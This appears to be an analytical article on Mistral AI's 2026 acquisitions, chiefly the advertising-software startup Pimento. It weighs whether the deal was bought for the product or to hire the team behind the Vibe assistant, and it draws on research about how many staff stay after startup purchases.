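Mistral hired the makers of advertising software to improve Vibe, a general assistant that shares a problem with their product. Vibe's users can be just as vague as the marketing staff whom Pimento's AI, Pix, had to question, and the longer an agent works by itself, the more work a misunderstanding wastes.

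Suppose a sales manager asks for help to "get everything ready for Thursday". If a chatbot misunderstands, it gives a useless answer and the manager rephrases the question. An agent may spend 20 minutes reading the wrong client's emails and drafting a presentation from them. It should have asked which client the manager meant, but if it asks ten such questions, the manager might as well do the work. Pimento's team had practice at judging when software should ask and when it should go ahead, for users who weren't programmers. Mistral's reported comments aren't this detailed, so the connection is an inference from what the two products do.

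Vibe had also become a complicated product. It handles many office and coding tasks and, according to Futurum Group, connects to Google Workspace, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub. Most users miss more features as a product gains them, so it made sense for Mistral to spend money on user experience.

The marketing explanation comes from two trade publications. FrenchWeb's September headline described Mistral as continuing its climb towards "applications métier", or software for particular kinds of business work. Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI acquiert Pimento et poursuit sa remontée vers les applications métier* (2026) uses the same headline and summarises FrenchWeb's article; AI agents wrote it, and it was published without a human check. The summary presents the purchase as Mistral's entry into marketing and advertising content. Kitson writes that Mistral is becoming a supplier of business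 tools and no longer wants only to build models for others to deploy.

Kitson cites no plan by Mistral to sell marketing software. Kitson bases the argument on what Pimento used to sell, Mistral's earlier purchases, and its decision in the summer to host other developers' models. According to Mistral AI, the first such model was to be GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hosting it shows that Mistral wants to earn money from computing even when customers prefer another company's model, a goal that has little to do with advertising.

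FrenchWeb's later coverage is closer to the hiring explanation. In October, it wrote that Koyeb, Emmi AI and Pimento had each brought Mistral different skills, and that Pimento had brought experience with creative tools that use AI. This describes what Pimento's people know rather than a business Mistral wanted to run, although their experience would also help Mistral sell creative tools.

Mistral can't have bought Pimento for its existing sales. Mistral's target for 2026 was €1 billion in revenue, up from €200 million the year before, according to Futurum Group. Pimento's operating income of €730,000 was less than a thousandth of that target, so even keeping every customer would not have visibly changed Mistral's results.

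A better argument for the marketing explanation is that Mistral could sell Pimento's software to far more people than Pimento could. A startup with perhaps a dozen employees has trouble getting through a large bank's purchasing process, with its security reviews and long contracts. Mistral has more than 125 large business customers, and nearly all of them must have marketing departments. If even a few dozen paid for an advertising tool inside Vibe, Mistral could earn more from it than Pimento ever did. Large software companies often buy small ones for this reason. But Mistral would have to keep or rebuild the tool, and no reported statement by the company mentions either.

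### What would settle the question

Pimento's staff would move to Mistral under either explanation, so the move doesn't favor either one. The explanations differ on what happens to the product, the customers and Vibe.

If Mistral wanted only the team, it would probably stop taking new Pimento customers, give existing ones a closing date and let them export their work. It would also improve Vibe in ways that help everyone, such as clearer questions and simpler menus. If Mistral wanted a marketing business, it would probably keep selling and supporting the software, under Pimento's name or its own. It would also add features to Vibe that only marketing teams need, such as a store of brand colours and logos, Instagram advert templates, or a way to post adverts straight to a campaign.

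New features in Vibe are better evidence of Mistral's interest in marketing than what happens to Pimento's website, though they take longer to appear. Mistral might keep Pimento's software running for several months just because customers had paid in advance. It might also close the software and rebuild the useful parts inside Vibe, in which case a closing notice would wrongly suggest that Mistral had no interest in marketing.

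Paquette and Rees called the future of the advertising business an open question in September, and later press coverage did not settle it. In November, Le Monde Informatique listed Pimento among Mistral's purchases as a company "dans le marketing" ("in marketing") but reported nothing about its software or customers. The most direct evidence would come from Pimento's website and customers. If the site still accepts new subscriptions and customers have received no closing date, Mistral has at least not shut the product down.

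The answer matters most to Pimento's customers. Marjolet, the invented sunscreen brand, would have put its brand material and past campaign results into the software. If the product closes, Marjolet needs its adverts in a form other software can edit. If Mistral keeps it, Marjolet needs to know who can now see its campaign results and whether anyone will use them to train AI models.

Mistral's product page for Vibe provides a little more evidence. In early December 2026, the page, *Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)*, presented Vibe as an agent for work and code and opened with a line about large codebases. In its main demonstration, a programmer asks how attackers stole passwords from a company's document-preview service, and Vibe explains the likely attack, repairs the software and tests the repair. The page's menu lists five industries that Mistral serves: energy and utilities, manufacturing,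 financial services, the public sector and cybersecurity.

The product page is only slight evidence that Mistral bought Pimento to hire its staff. A company that had just entered marketing software might be expected to display it more prominently, but the purchase had been public for only eleven weeks, and a small new feature would appear in Vibe's release notes long before it reached the top of a product page. The list of industries is also weak evidence, since banks and manufacturers advertise too. A check in the autumn of 2027 would be much more informative.

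### The other four purchases

Mistral bought at least five companies between February and early November 2026. The table gives the date each purchase was announced or first reported in the press.

| Company | Date | Activity | Staff | Price | Destination at Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | 17 February | Cloud platform for running applications | 13 employees and 3 co-founders | Undisclosed at announcement | Engineering, for Mistral Compute |
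| Emmi AI | 22 May | AI for industrial simulation | More than 30, plus the co-founders | Undisclosed; an estimate of €330 million is unconfirmed | Science and Applied AI |
| Pimento | 21 September | Software that makes adverts | Undisclosed; perhaps 11 to 17, judging by its accounts | "Several million euros"; reportedly €12.7 million with shares | Engineering and product, for Vibe |
| New Material | Mid-October | Design of AI products | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | New Solutions Design team |
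| SkipLabs | 6 November | Programming tools | 6 engineers | Undisclosed | New Language team |

**Koyeb** ran a "serverless" cloud platform, which lets developers run programs without managing the servers themselves. The platform finds machines to run each program and adds more when demand rises. Koyeb (2026) announced that it would bring "its platform, technology, and team" to Mistral Compute, through which Mistral offers other organisations the kind of infrastructure it uses itself. TechCrunch's *Mistral AI buys Koyeb in first acquisition to back its cloud ambitions* reports that the staff would also help Mistral install models on customers' own hardware and make better use of its GPUs.

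Koyeb quickly told customers on its user forum that the platform would keep operating and become a core part of Mistral Compute over the following months. Pulse 2.0's *Mistral AI Acquiring Koyeb To Advance Buildout Of AI Infrastructure* reports that existing customers kept their terms, while new ones had to choose a paid plan because the free one took too much work to run. Koyeb also told customers that the purchase involved no immediate transfer of their data.

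When Mistral wanted a product as well as its makers, the announcements named the product, placed it in Mistral's range and explained what customers should expect. The reported statements about Pimento, by contrast, cover only the staff. The Koyeb deal also brought in staff, and French Tech Journal's headline on it used the word "acquihire", but a purchase can bring in people and still keep the product running.

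**Emmi AI**, from the Austrian city of Linz, builds AI models that predict physical behaviour, such as how molten plastic fills a mould or how a car performs in a safety test. Conventional simulation software solves the equations of physics again for each design, which can take days. A model trained on many earlier examples can estimate the result for a new design almost at once. Mistral AI argues that engineers now examine a handful of variants when they should be exploring thousands. However, the estimate may be poor for a design unlike those in the training data, which is a serious risk for aircraft parts.

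Mistral AI said in *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) that it wanted to strengthen its position with industrial customers and speed up its own physics research. Six days after the purchase of Emmi AI became public, Mistral launched a set of AI tools for industrial engineering that included Emmi AI's technology. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) names Airbus, BMW and ASML as existing partners for the tools and lists crash simulation as one of BMW's uses.

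Mistral also made Linz, where Emmi AI's team was based, an official location alongside cities such as Paris, London and Singapore, according to DORDA, the law firm that advised Emmi AI. The Pimento deal didn't require a new location because both companies were in Paris.

The price of Emmi AI is uncertain. Kitson calls €330 million an estimate but does not name its source, and Techzine reported at the time of the deal that the financial details were undisclosed. Given the other errors in Kitson's article, the figure needs better support.

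A price of €330 million for Emmi AI isn't impossible. The law firm DORDA called the deal one of the most significant in European AI, which suggests a large sum, though law firms often describe their work that way. But €330 million would come to about €10 million for each person who joined, roughly ten times the estimate for Pimento, and Emmi AI was only about a year and a half old. Paying in cash would have used almost a fifth of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in 2025. Mistral seems more likely to have paid mostly in shares, which would have diluted the existing owners by a little under 3% at its 2025 valuation. Its filings should show the new shares if it issued any.

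If the estimate is right, Emmi AI cost about 26 times as much as Pimento, and most of Mistral's known acquisition spending went to industry. Until better evidence appears, staff numbers are a safer way to compare the size of the two deals.

**New Material** was a design studio that claimed six years' experience with AI in fields such as cars, retail, law and health. FrenchWeb explains its work with the example of a company's legal department. A language model can summarise a contract, but a tool for lawyers also has to find the right documents, show them only to people with permission, point to the clause behind each answer and let someone approve a change. If lawyers must copy everything from one program to another, they may stop using the tool.

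The studio's staff became Solutions Design, a team that builds such tools with customers and tells Mistral's product developers what those customers need. If several customers ask to see the documents an answer is based on, Mistral can build that feature once for all of them. FrenchWeb notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investing in the same kind of work.

New Material is the closest match to Pimento among the five. Both companies knew how to turn an AI model into something non-programmers could use, and Mistral bought them within about a month of each other. New Material's team works on tools for particular customers, while Pimento's works on the assistant Mistral offers to everyone. The two purchases suggest that Mistral considered its products harder to use than they needed to be.

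**SkipLabs** made tools for programmers. Its founder, Julien Verlaguet, is a former Meta engineer, and its team specialised in software that checks other software for errors. An AI agent needs such checks because it can write code that looks right but does the wrong thing. Le Monde Informatique says existing tools don't fully solve this, since a human programmer can work out a vague error message but an agent needs information precise enough to act on. The checks also have to be fast, because the agent may run them many times while it writes.

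SkipLabs had relevant experience with both problems. Its Skip framework updates a calculation when some of the data changes, without redoing all the work, and the same approach could make repeated checks much quicker. Its AI agent, Skipper, wrote the server side of applications and checked that the parts of the code were consistent. The new Language team will build tools that test generated code before a programmer sees it, according to LeMagIT's *IA agentique et programmation réactive* (2026). Mistral has not announced which products will use these tools, or when.

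### Whether the purchases serve one plan

Mistral described its aim in May 2026 as building "full-stack AI solutions for enterprises and governments", with models, computing and products from one company.

An open-weight developer has a particular reason to want all three, because customers can run its models without its help and the models alone may bring in little money. Mistral can charge for the machines, for adapting its models to a customer's needs, and for products like Vibe. Competition is another reason. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) points out that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish strong models, so openness no longer sets Mistral apart.

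The same article argues that Mistral is following a single plan, in which "acquisitions ciblées" (targeted acquisitions), European data centres, business software and industrial partnerships can each help the others. For example, a team that trains large models runs into the same hardware limits as customers who rent the hardware, and a company with its own competitive model can adapt its products more freely. Techzine similarly described the Koyeb purchase as a way for Mistral to rely less on other companies' clouds.

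Models, computing and products cover almost everything an AI company could buy, so this claim would also fit the purchase of a chip designer, a translation service or a maker of accounting software. A purchase should count as evidence of a plan only if Mistral kept the acquired company's technology and either already had a specific product that needed it or launched one at about the same time.

Mistral Compute was already on offer and needed a platform like Koyeb's, and Emmi AI's simulation models went into a product line that Mistral presented within a week. Futurum Group considers the industrial offer the most distinctive part of Mistral's strategy, because a developer can't easily reproduce its physics skills by training a general model a little further. It also warns that Mistral has yet to show that the technology works across many customers' factories and design offices.

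The SkipLabs purchase comes close. Its purpose is clear, because Vibe writes code and needs to check it, but it is too early to tell how much of SkipLabs' own software Mistral will use. New Material also fits, in a different way. Mistral already sold help with choosing and building AI tools, and the design studio brought more people who could do that work, but little technology to keep.

Pimento fits Mistral's plan only through Vibe. Mistral's announcements from the first half of the year gave no reason to expect it to buy an advertising company. In May it wrote that it wanted to put AI into "critical workflows", and its examples were aircraft, cars and chip-making machines. But someone who knew the plan might well have expected Mistral to hire people who could make an AI assistant easier to use. Pimento's team therefore makes sense in the full stack, although its advertising business is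 unlike Mistral's other purchases.

Another, simpler explanation for the smaller purchases is that Mistral needed skilled people quickly and bought companies to get them. It had an assistant, an industrial business, a cloud service and a model laboratory to staff, so almost any good technical team would have suited one of them. The purchases would then fit the strategy even if nobody had chosen the companies as a set.

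Several details support this account. In all five cases, Mistral announced or confirmed where the staff would work, even when it gave no price or plans for the product. Koyeb, Emmi AI, Pimento and SkipLabs together probably brought in about 70 people, nearly half of them from Emmi AI. SkipLabs had published its Skip framework as open source, so Mistral could have used the code without buying the company. The purchase added six engineers who understood the code and already worked well together.

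SkipLabs also doesn't seem to have needed to sell. It raised $8 million in 2025, according to Le Monde Informatique. If each of its six engineers cost $300,000 a year, including computing and an office, that money would have lasted more than four years. Mistral therefore probably had to offer the team something attractive, such as valuable shares or the chance to work on a much larger product. The same may be true of Pimento, whose accounts suggest it had some money left.

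Mistral built most of the full stack itself. In March 2026 it borrowed €830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, and it had announced a €1.2 billion plan for Sweden, according to Futurum Group. Pimento's reported price is about 1.5% of the March loan. Mistral also trained its main language models, including Large 4, which it presented in October and which appears in the December demonstration of Vibe. Without buying Pimento, New Material and SkipLabs, Mistral would still have had its models, data centres and assistant.

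The hiring account and the full-stack account are compatible, since a company with a plan has to hire people to carry it out. The Koyeb and Emmi AI purchases are evidence of Mistral's direction, because it took on their products and made commitments to customers. The Pimento purchase is much weaker evidence. It shows that Mistral wanted to improve Vibe and was willing to pay perhaps €1 million per person for help, several times the normal cost of recruiting an engineer or a designer.

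A higher price can be reasonable for a team that starts work together on the first day and whose founders have already built and sold an AI product. But unlike ordinary recruitment, the purchase also left Mistral with customers, contracts and software to maintain or shut down, and with more product teams to manage. Le Fil IA points out that managing product teams is very different from the research Mistral became known for. If the team breaks up within a year or two, Mistral will have paid more than it would have to hire its members individually, and some of them will have left.

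## Whether teams bought this way stay

No published account gives the conditions on the Pimento founders' shares, any bonus for staying, or how long anyone agreed to stay, so the best guide is what happened to other acquired teams. In a large American study, about a third of acquired staff left in the first year, nearly three times the rate for people the same buyers had hired normally. Retention was much better in a smaller group of deals more like this one.

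### Why a company buys a team it could recruit

Mistral could have offered each of Pimento's employees a job without paying Pimento's investors or taking over its contracts. In *Acqui-Hiring* (2013), the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky asked why Silicon Valley's big companies didn't do this, since California law leaves engineers almost free to join a rival. They attributed it largely to reputation. Founders who take investors' money and then go to better jobs leave those investors with an empty company, which makes it harder for the founders to raise money again. A sale returns something to the investors and lets the founders say they sold a company. For founders who may want to start another one, that can be worth giving up part of what the buyer would otherwise have paid them.

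The argument fits Pimento well. Its backers included well-known figures in French AI, whom the founders will probably meet again. If Mistral had hired the staff away instead of buying the company, it would have taken the team from a startup backed by Bpifrance, one of Mistral's own shareholders.

There are also reasons to want the whole team, which J. Daniel Kim, later a management professor at the Wharton School, sets out in *Predictable Exodus* (2019). A buyer can see what a startup's team has produced together, which is better evidence than a job interview, but it usually can't see who did what. Kim uses an old example from economics, in which two men lift heavy cargo into a truck and nobody watching can measure how much each one lifts. An outsider could tell that Pimento's AI asked users sensible questions, but not which employee was responsible. People who work together for years also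 get better at working together, and they can't take all of that improvement to a new job alone. Kim cites research on inventors whose own output suffered in the long run after a close collaborator died young.

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023, revised June 2025) models two rivals that can each buy a startup working in a market unrelated to theirs. One may buy mainly to keep the team from the other, even when the purchase would lose money on its own. Suppose a team costs €10 million and would bring the buyer €8 million of benefit. Buying it loses €2 million, but the buyer would lose more if the rival used the same team to take €5 million of its profits. The economists call this talent hoarding. It can put people where they are less useful, leave consumers worse off and make the acquired employees' jobs less secure.

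Benkert and colleagues show that hoarding talent, or buying a team to keep it from a rival, can be rational, but not how often it happens. It is possible but unlikely in Pimento's case. Pimento worked in an unrelated market, as their model assumes, but the model also assumes that a rival wanted the team, and no published report names another bidder. About a dozen people who made advertising software would hardly have changed Mistral's competition with OpenAI, and Mistral gave them a definite job.

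### How many acquired staff leave

Kim used US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. The main sample covers 230,000 workers who joined their new employers through 3,700 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired in the same years, and also matched the two groups by earnings, age and sex.

In Kim's study of startup acquisitions, 34% of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of similar ordinary hires. The study counts calendar years, so the first year is not exactly the twelve months after closing. Kim estimates that the gap later narrowed from 22 percentage points to 8. This suggests that people find out quickly whether a new employer suits them. Kim's explanation for the gap is that ordinary hires choose their employer, whereas most startup staff learn who the buyer is after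 the founders and investors have decided.

In ordinary jobs, the best-paid quarter of staff stay longer than others. Among acquired workers, Kim found that high earners were especially likely to leave, though only after two years. They may have been waiting for their shares, but this is a guess because the records contain no contracts.

The records also don't separate resignations from dismissals. Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who never really joined the buyer, and found that those who left later were not much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. Mass dismissals are therefore unlikely to explain the departures, though some of the 34% surely didn't choose to go.

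Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached the same conclusion from different data. They used two decades of purchases of venture-backed startups and more than 30 million résumés to compare acquired employees with people the same buyers hired directly in the same year. Toby Stuart calls these pairs "twins" in Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?* Acquired employees left at a much higher rate, and the gap was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were highest in important executive, technical and sales jobs, so buyers tended to lose the people they would most want to keep.

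Both studies include purchases made for a product, a patent or a customer list, where the buyer may not have cared much whether the staff stayed. Aaron Chatterji and Arun Patro studied only acqui-hires, roughly 100 of them from 2009 to 2013. According to Kim, who cites their work, the buyers shut down the startup's product in the vast majority of cases, yet about 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year, about the same as the 88% for ordinary hires in the census data. Chatterji and Patro collected their small sample by hand, so it may over-represent well-known buyers and deals that people were happy to talk about. But the deals in it resemble the Pimento purchase more closely than the average deal in the census data does.

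### What carries over to a small French team

The American rates probably overstate the risk for Pimento. Kim counted resignations and dismissals together, and French employers need a legally valid reason to dismiss someone, so fewer of those departures would happen in France. The two companies are also unusually close in age. In *Predictable Exodus*, the buyers were generally much older and larger than the startups, and former employees complained of meetings, procedures and slow decisions. Mistral is far bigger than Pimento but six months younger. Both companies are in Paris, so nobody has to move house, and *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) lists forced relocation among the things that affect whether people stay.

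Some differences, however, suggest that Pimento's staff may be more likely to leave than those in the census study. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of that study, found that the gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary staff was smaller for acquired staff who had worked at the startup for longer. Pimento had only five people in late 2023, according to French Tech Journal, so if it had 11 or more by the sale, as its accounts suggest, most had been there for less than three years. The census data also end in 2011, long before the present competition for people who can build AI products.

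Kim's method of predicting departures won't work for Pimento because it relies on where employees went when they left a startup before the sale, and Pimento can't have lost more than a few. The average startup in the study had lost 160. If those employees had mostly gone to other young companies, the remaining staff were more likely to leave an established buyer. Staff from the quarter of startups where this pattern was strongest were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than staff from the quarter where it was weakest.

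### The rates applied to a team of ten

Pimento's headcount at the sale is undisclosed, so these estimates use a hypothetical ten people joining Mistral. Between three and four of them would leave in the first year at Kim's rate for acquired staff, compared with about one at the rate for ordinary hires. Kim's main sample leaves out founders and the earliest employees. If two of the ten are the founders, the rates strictly apply only to the other eight. Between two and three of those eight would leave at the rate for acquired staff, compared with about one at the rate for ordinary hires.

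With so few people, chance matters a lot. The table gives the probability of each result for all ten, if each person decides independently.

| Departures in the first year | At 12%, the rate for ordinary hires | At 34%, the rate for acquired staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% |
| One | 38% | 8% |
| Two | 23% | 19% |
| Three | 8% | 26% |
| Four or more | 2% | 46% |

An outsider could learn almost nothing from two departures, because two are about equally likely at either rate. No departures, or four or more, would be real evidence of which rate applies. But colleagues influence one another's decisions, so a real team is more likely than the table implies to stay whole or leave in a group.

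Departures also raise the cost per remaining employee. The reported total of €12.7 million works out to €1.27 million for each of the ten people. If the team shrinks at Kim's rate, that rises to about €1.9 million after a year, or less if those who leave have to give up shares.

### What Mistral can do to keep them

Buyers usually try to keep staff through **vesting**, in which people earn shares or pay in stages as long as they stay in the job. Contracts in startup purchases typically spread this over three to four years, according to Kim, who cites Coyle and Polsky. Suppose Mistral promised an engineer 4,000 shares over four years, with nothing before the first anniversary. The engineer would get none by resigning after eleven months, but after twelve would own 1,000 shares, worth about €37,000 at the price the reported deal implies, and would then earn about 83 more each month. Founders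 who already received Mistral shares for their stake in Pimento need a different arrangement, in which Mistral can buy the shares back cheaply if the founders leave early.

Vesting costs the buyer little when people leave, generously rewards those who stay, and gives everyone a reason to want Mistral to do well. But it can only keep people at the company, and an engineer who has lost interest may do the minimum until the next shares arrive. The promised shares are a weaker reason to stay if Mistral's value falls. Even if it rises, a competitor's cash salary may look better because the shares are unlisted. Several people leaving shortly after an anniversary, especially the first, would be a sign that vesting had failed.

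**Deferred payment** holds back part of the purchase price until a later date. It works best on founders, who usually receive much of the price, and gives little reason to stay to an employee who owned few or no shares in Pimento. The sum can be fixed in cash, so it doesn't depend on Mistral's valuation. Buyers often tie the payment to a target, which does harm if it is badly chosen. A target based on sales of Pimento's software would give the founders a reason to keep selling adverts when Mistral wants them to work on Vibe, while one based on the number of Vibe users would be mostly outside their control. Signs of failure would be a founder leaving soon after the payment date or a dispute over whether the team had met the target.

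Yahoo bought Dialpad, an internet-calling startup, in 2005, and almost all of its 40 employees joined Yahoo. Kim reports that more than 70% of them left within three years, despite financial incentives to stay, because they disliked working under Yahoo's bureaucracy. Yahoo eventually closed the business they had come to build.

Mistral also has to decide whether to keep the team together. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* found that acquired staff stayed at a rate closer to normal when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Keeping people together also preserves a group that already works well, which is presumably what Mistral paid extra for. Mistral kept SkipLabs' engineers together as its Language team and New Material as Solutions Design. DORDA reports that Emmi AI's staff went into two existing units.

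Pimento looks more like Emmi AI in this respect. Mistral announced no separate unit for its staff, and there are good reasons not to create one. Vibe is one product, and a separate group might design features that don't fit the rest of it. An engineer who sits with Vibe's other engineers will also learn the code faster. But if Mistral spreads ten people across five teams, it has in effect recruited ten individuals at a very high price. Outsiders would see former colleagues take unrelated job titles and then leave one at a time. A team that stays together can also leave together, for a competitor or a new startup.

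Mistral's last choice is **how much authority to give the founders**. The published census study found a smaller gap in departures where the founders stayed, and Kim also names founders' departures as an important factor in losing the rest of the team. One founder interviewed for *Predictable Exodus* said that in a large organisation "you no longer get to own a part of the product". Mistral could avoid this by giving Facq or Yany charge of a specific part of Vibe, such as how it asks for missing information, and the power to release changes to it.

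Giving a founder real authority means taking it from someone who already has it, which is why buyers often give founders a senior title and little else. The buyer also has to trust that people who ran a company of a dozen can run part of a much larger product. Yany knows what to expect, because Apple bought his first employer, a photography startup, French Tech Journal reports. He moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI for the iPhone before returning to Paris in 2018. A founder's authority was probably nominal if the new title comes without a team or product, or if the founder moves to an advisory role within months.

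### Public signs over the next two years

LinkedIn profiles will be the easiest way to see who stayed. Someone should record now who worked at Pimento in September 2026, because people edit their profiles and a count made in 2028 would miss those who left quickly. The number who ever list Mistral as their employer matters too, since some may never have joined.

Early 2028 is a better time to count who has stayed at Mistral than the first anniversary, in about late September 2027. If shares first vest on the anniversary, people will resign afterwards, and engineers and managers in France commonly have to work three months' notice. A second count at the end of 2028 would catch high earners who waited longer. If we assume the team has ten people, eight or more still at Mistral in early 2028 would be a good result. Six would be normal for an American purchase but poor for a deal whose main purpose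 was to hire.

If both founders are still at Mistral after two years and lead work on Vibe, the purchase has probably gone well, even if a few others have left. If both leave in the first year, more of the team will probably follow.

Acquired employees may stay without being fully engaged in their work. Business Report's *How to build culture after an acquisition* summarises a study of 15 purchases by one multinational, in which acquired employees often reported being less engaged than their colleagues for five years or more. Whether the team's work reaches users is therefore a better test of the purchase than whether the team stays. Signs of this could include former Pimento staff presenting new Vibe features at Mistral's events or signing its technical posts, and release notes that show Vibe getting better at working out what people want. The number of Vibe users is a poor measure of the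 team's work, because a stronger model or one large corporate contract would also raise it.

If Mistral advertises for a new head of user experience for Vibe in 2027, or buys another small company to do the same work, the Pimento team has probably left or stopped doing the job Mistral bought it for. Job adverts could show this before the team's profiles do.
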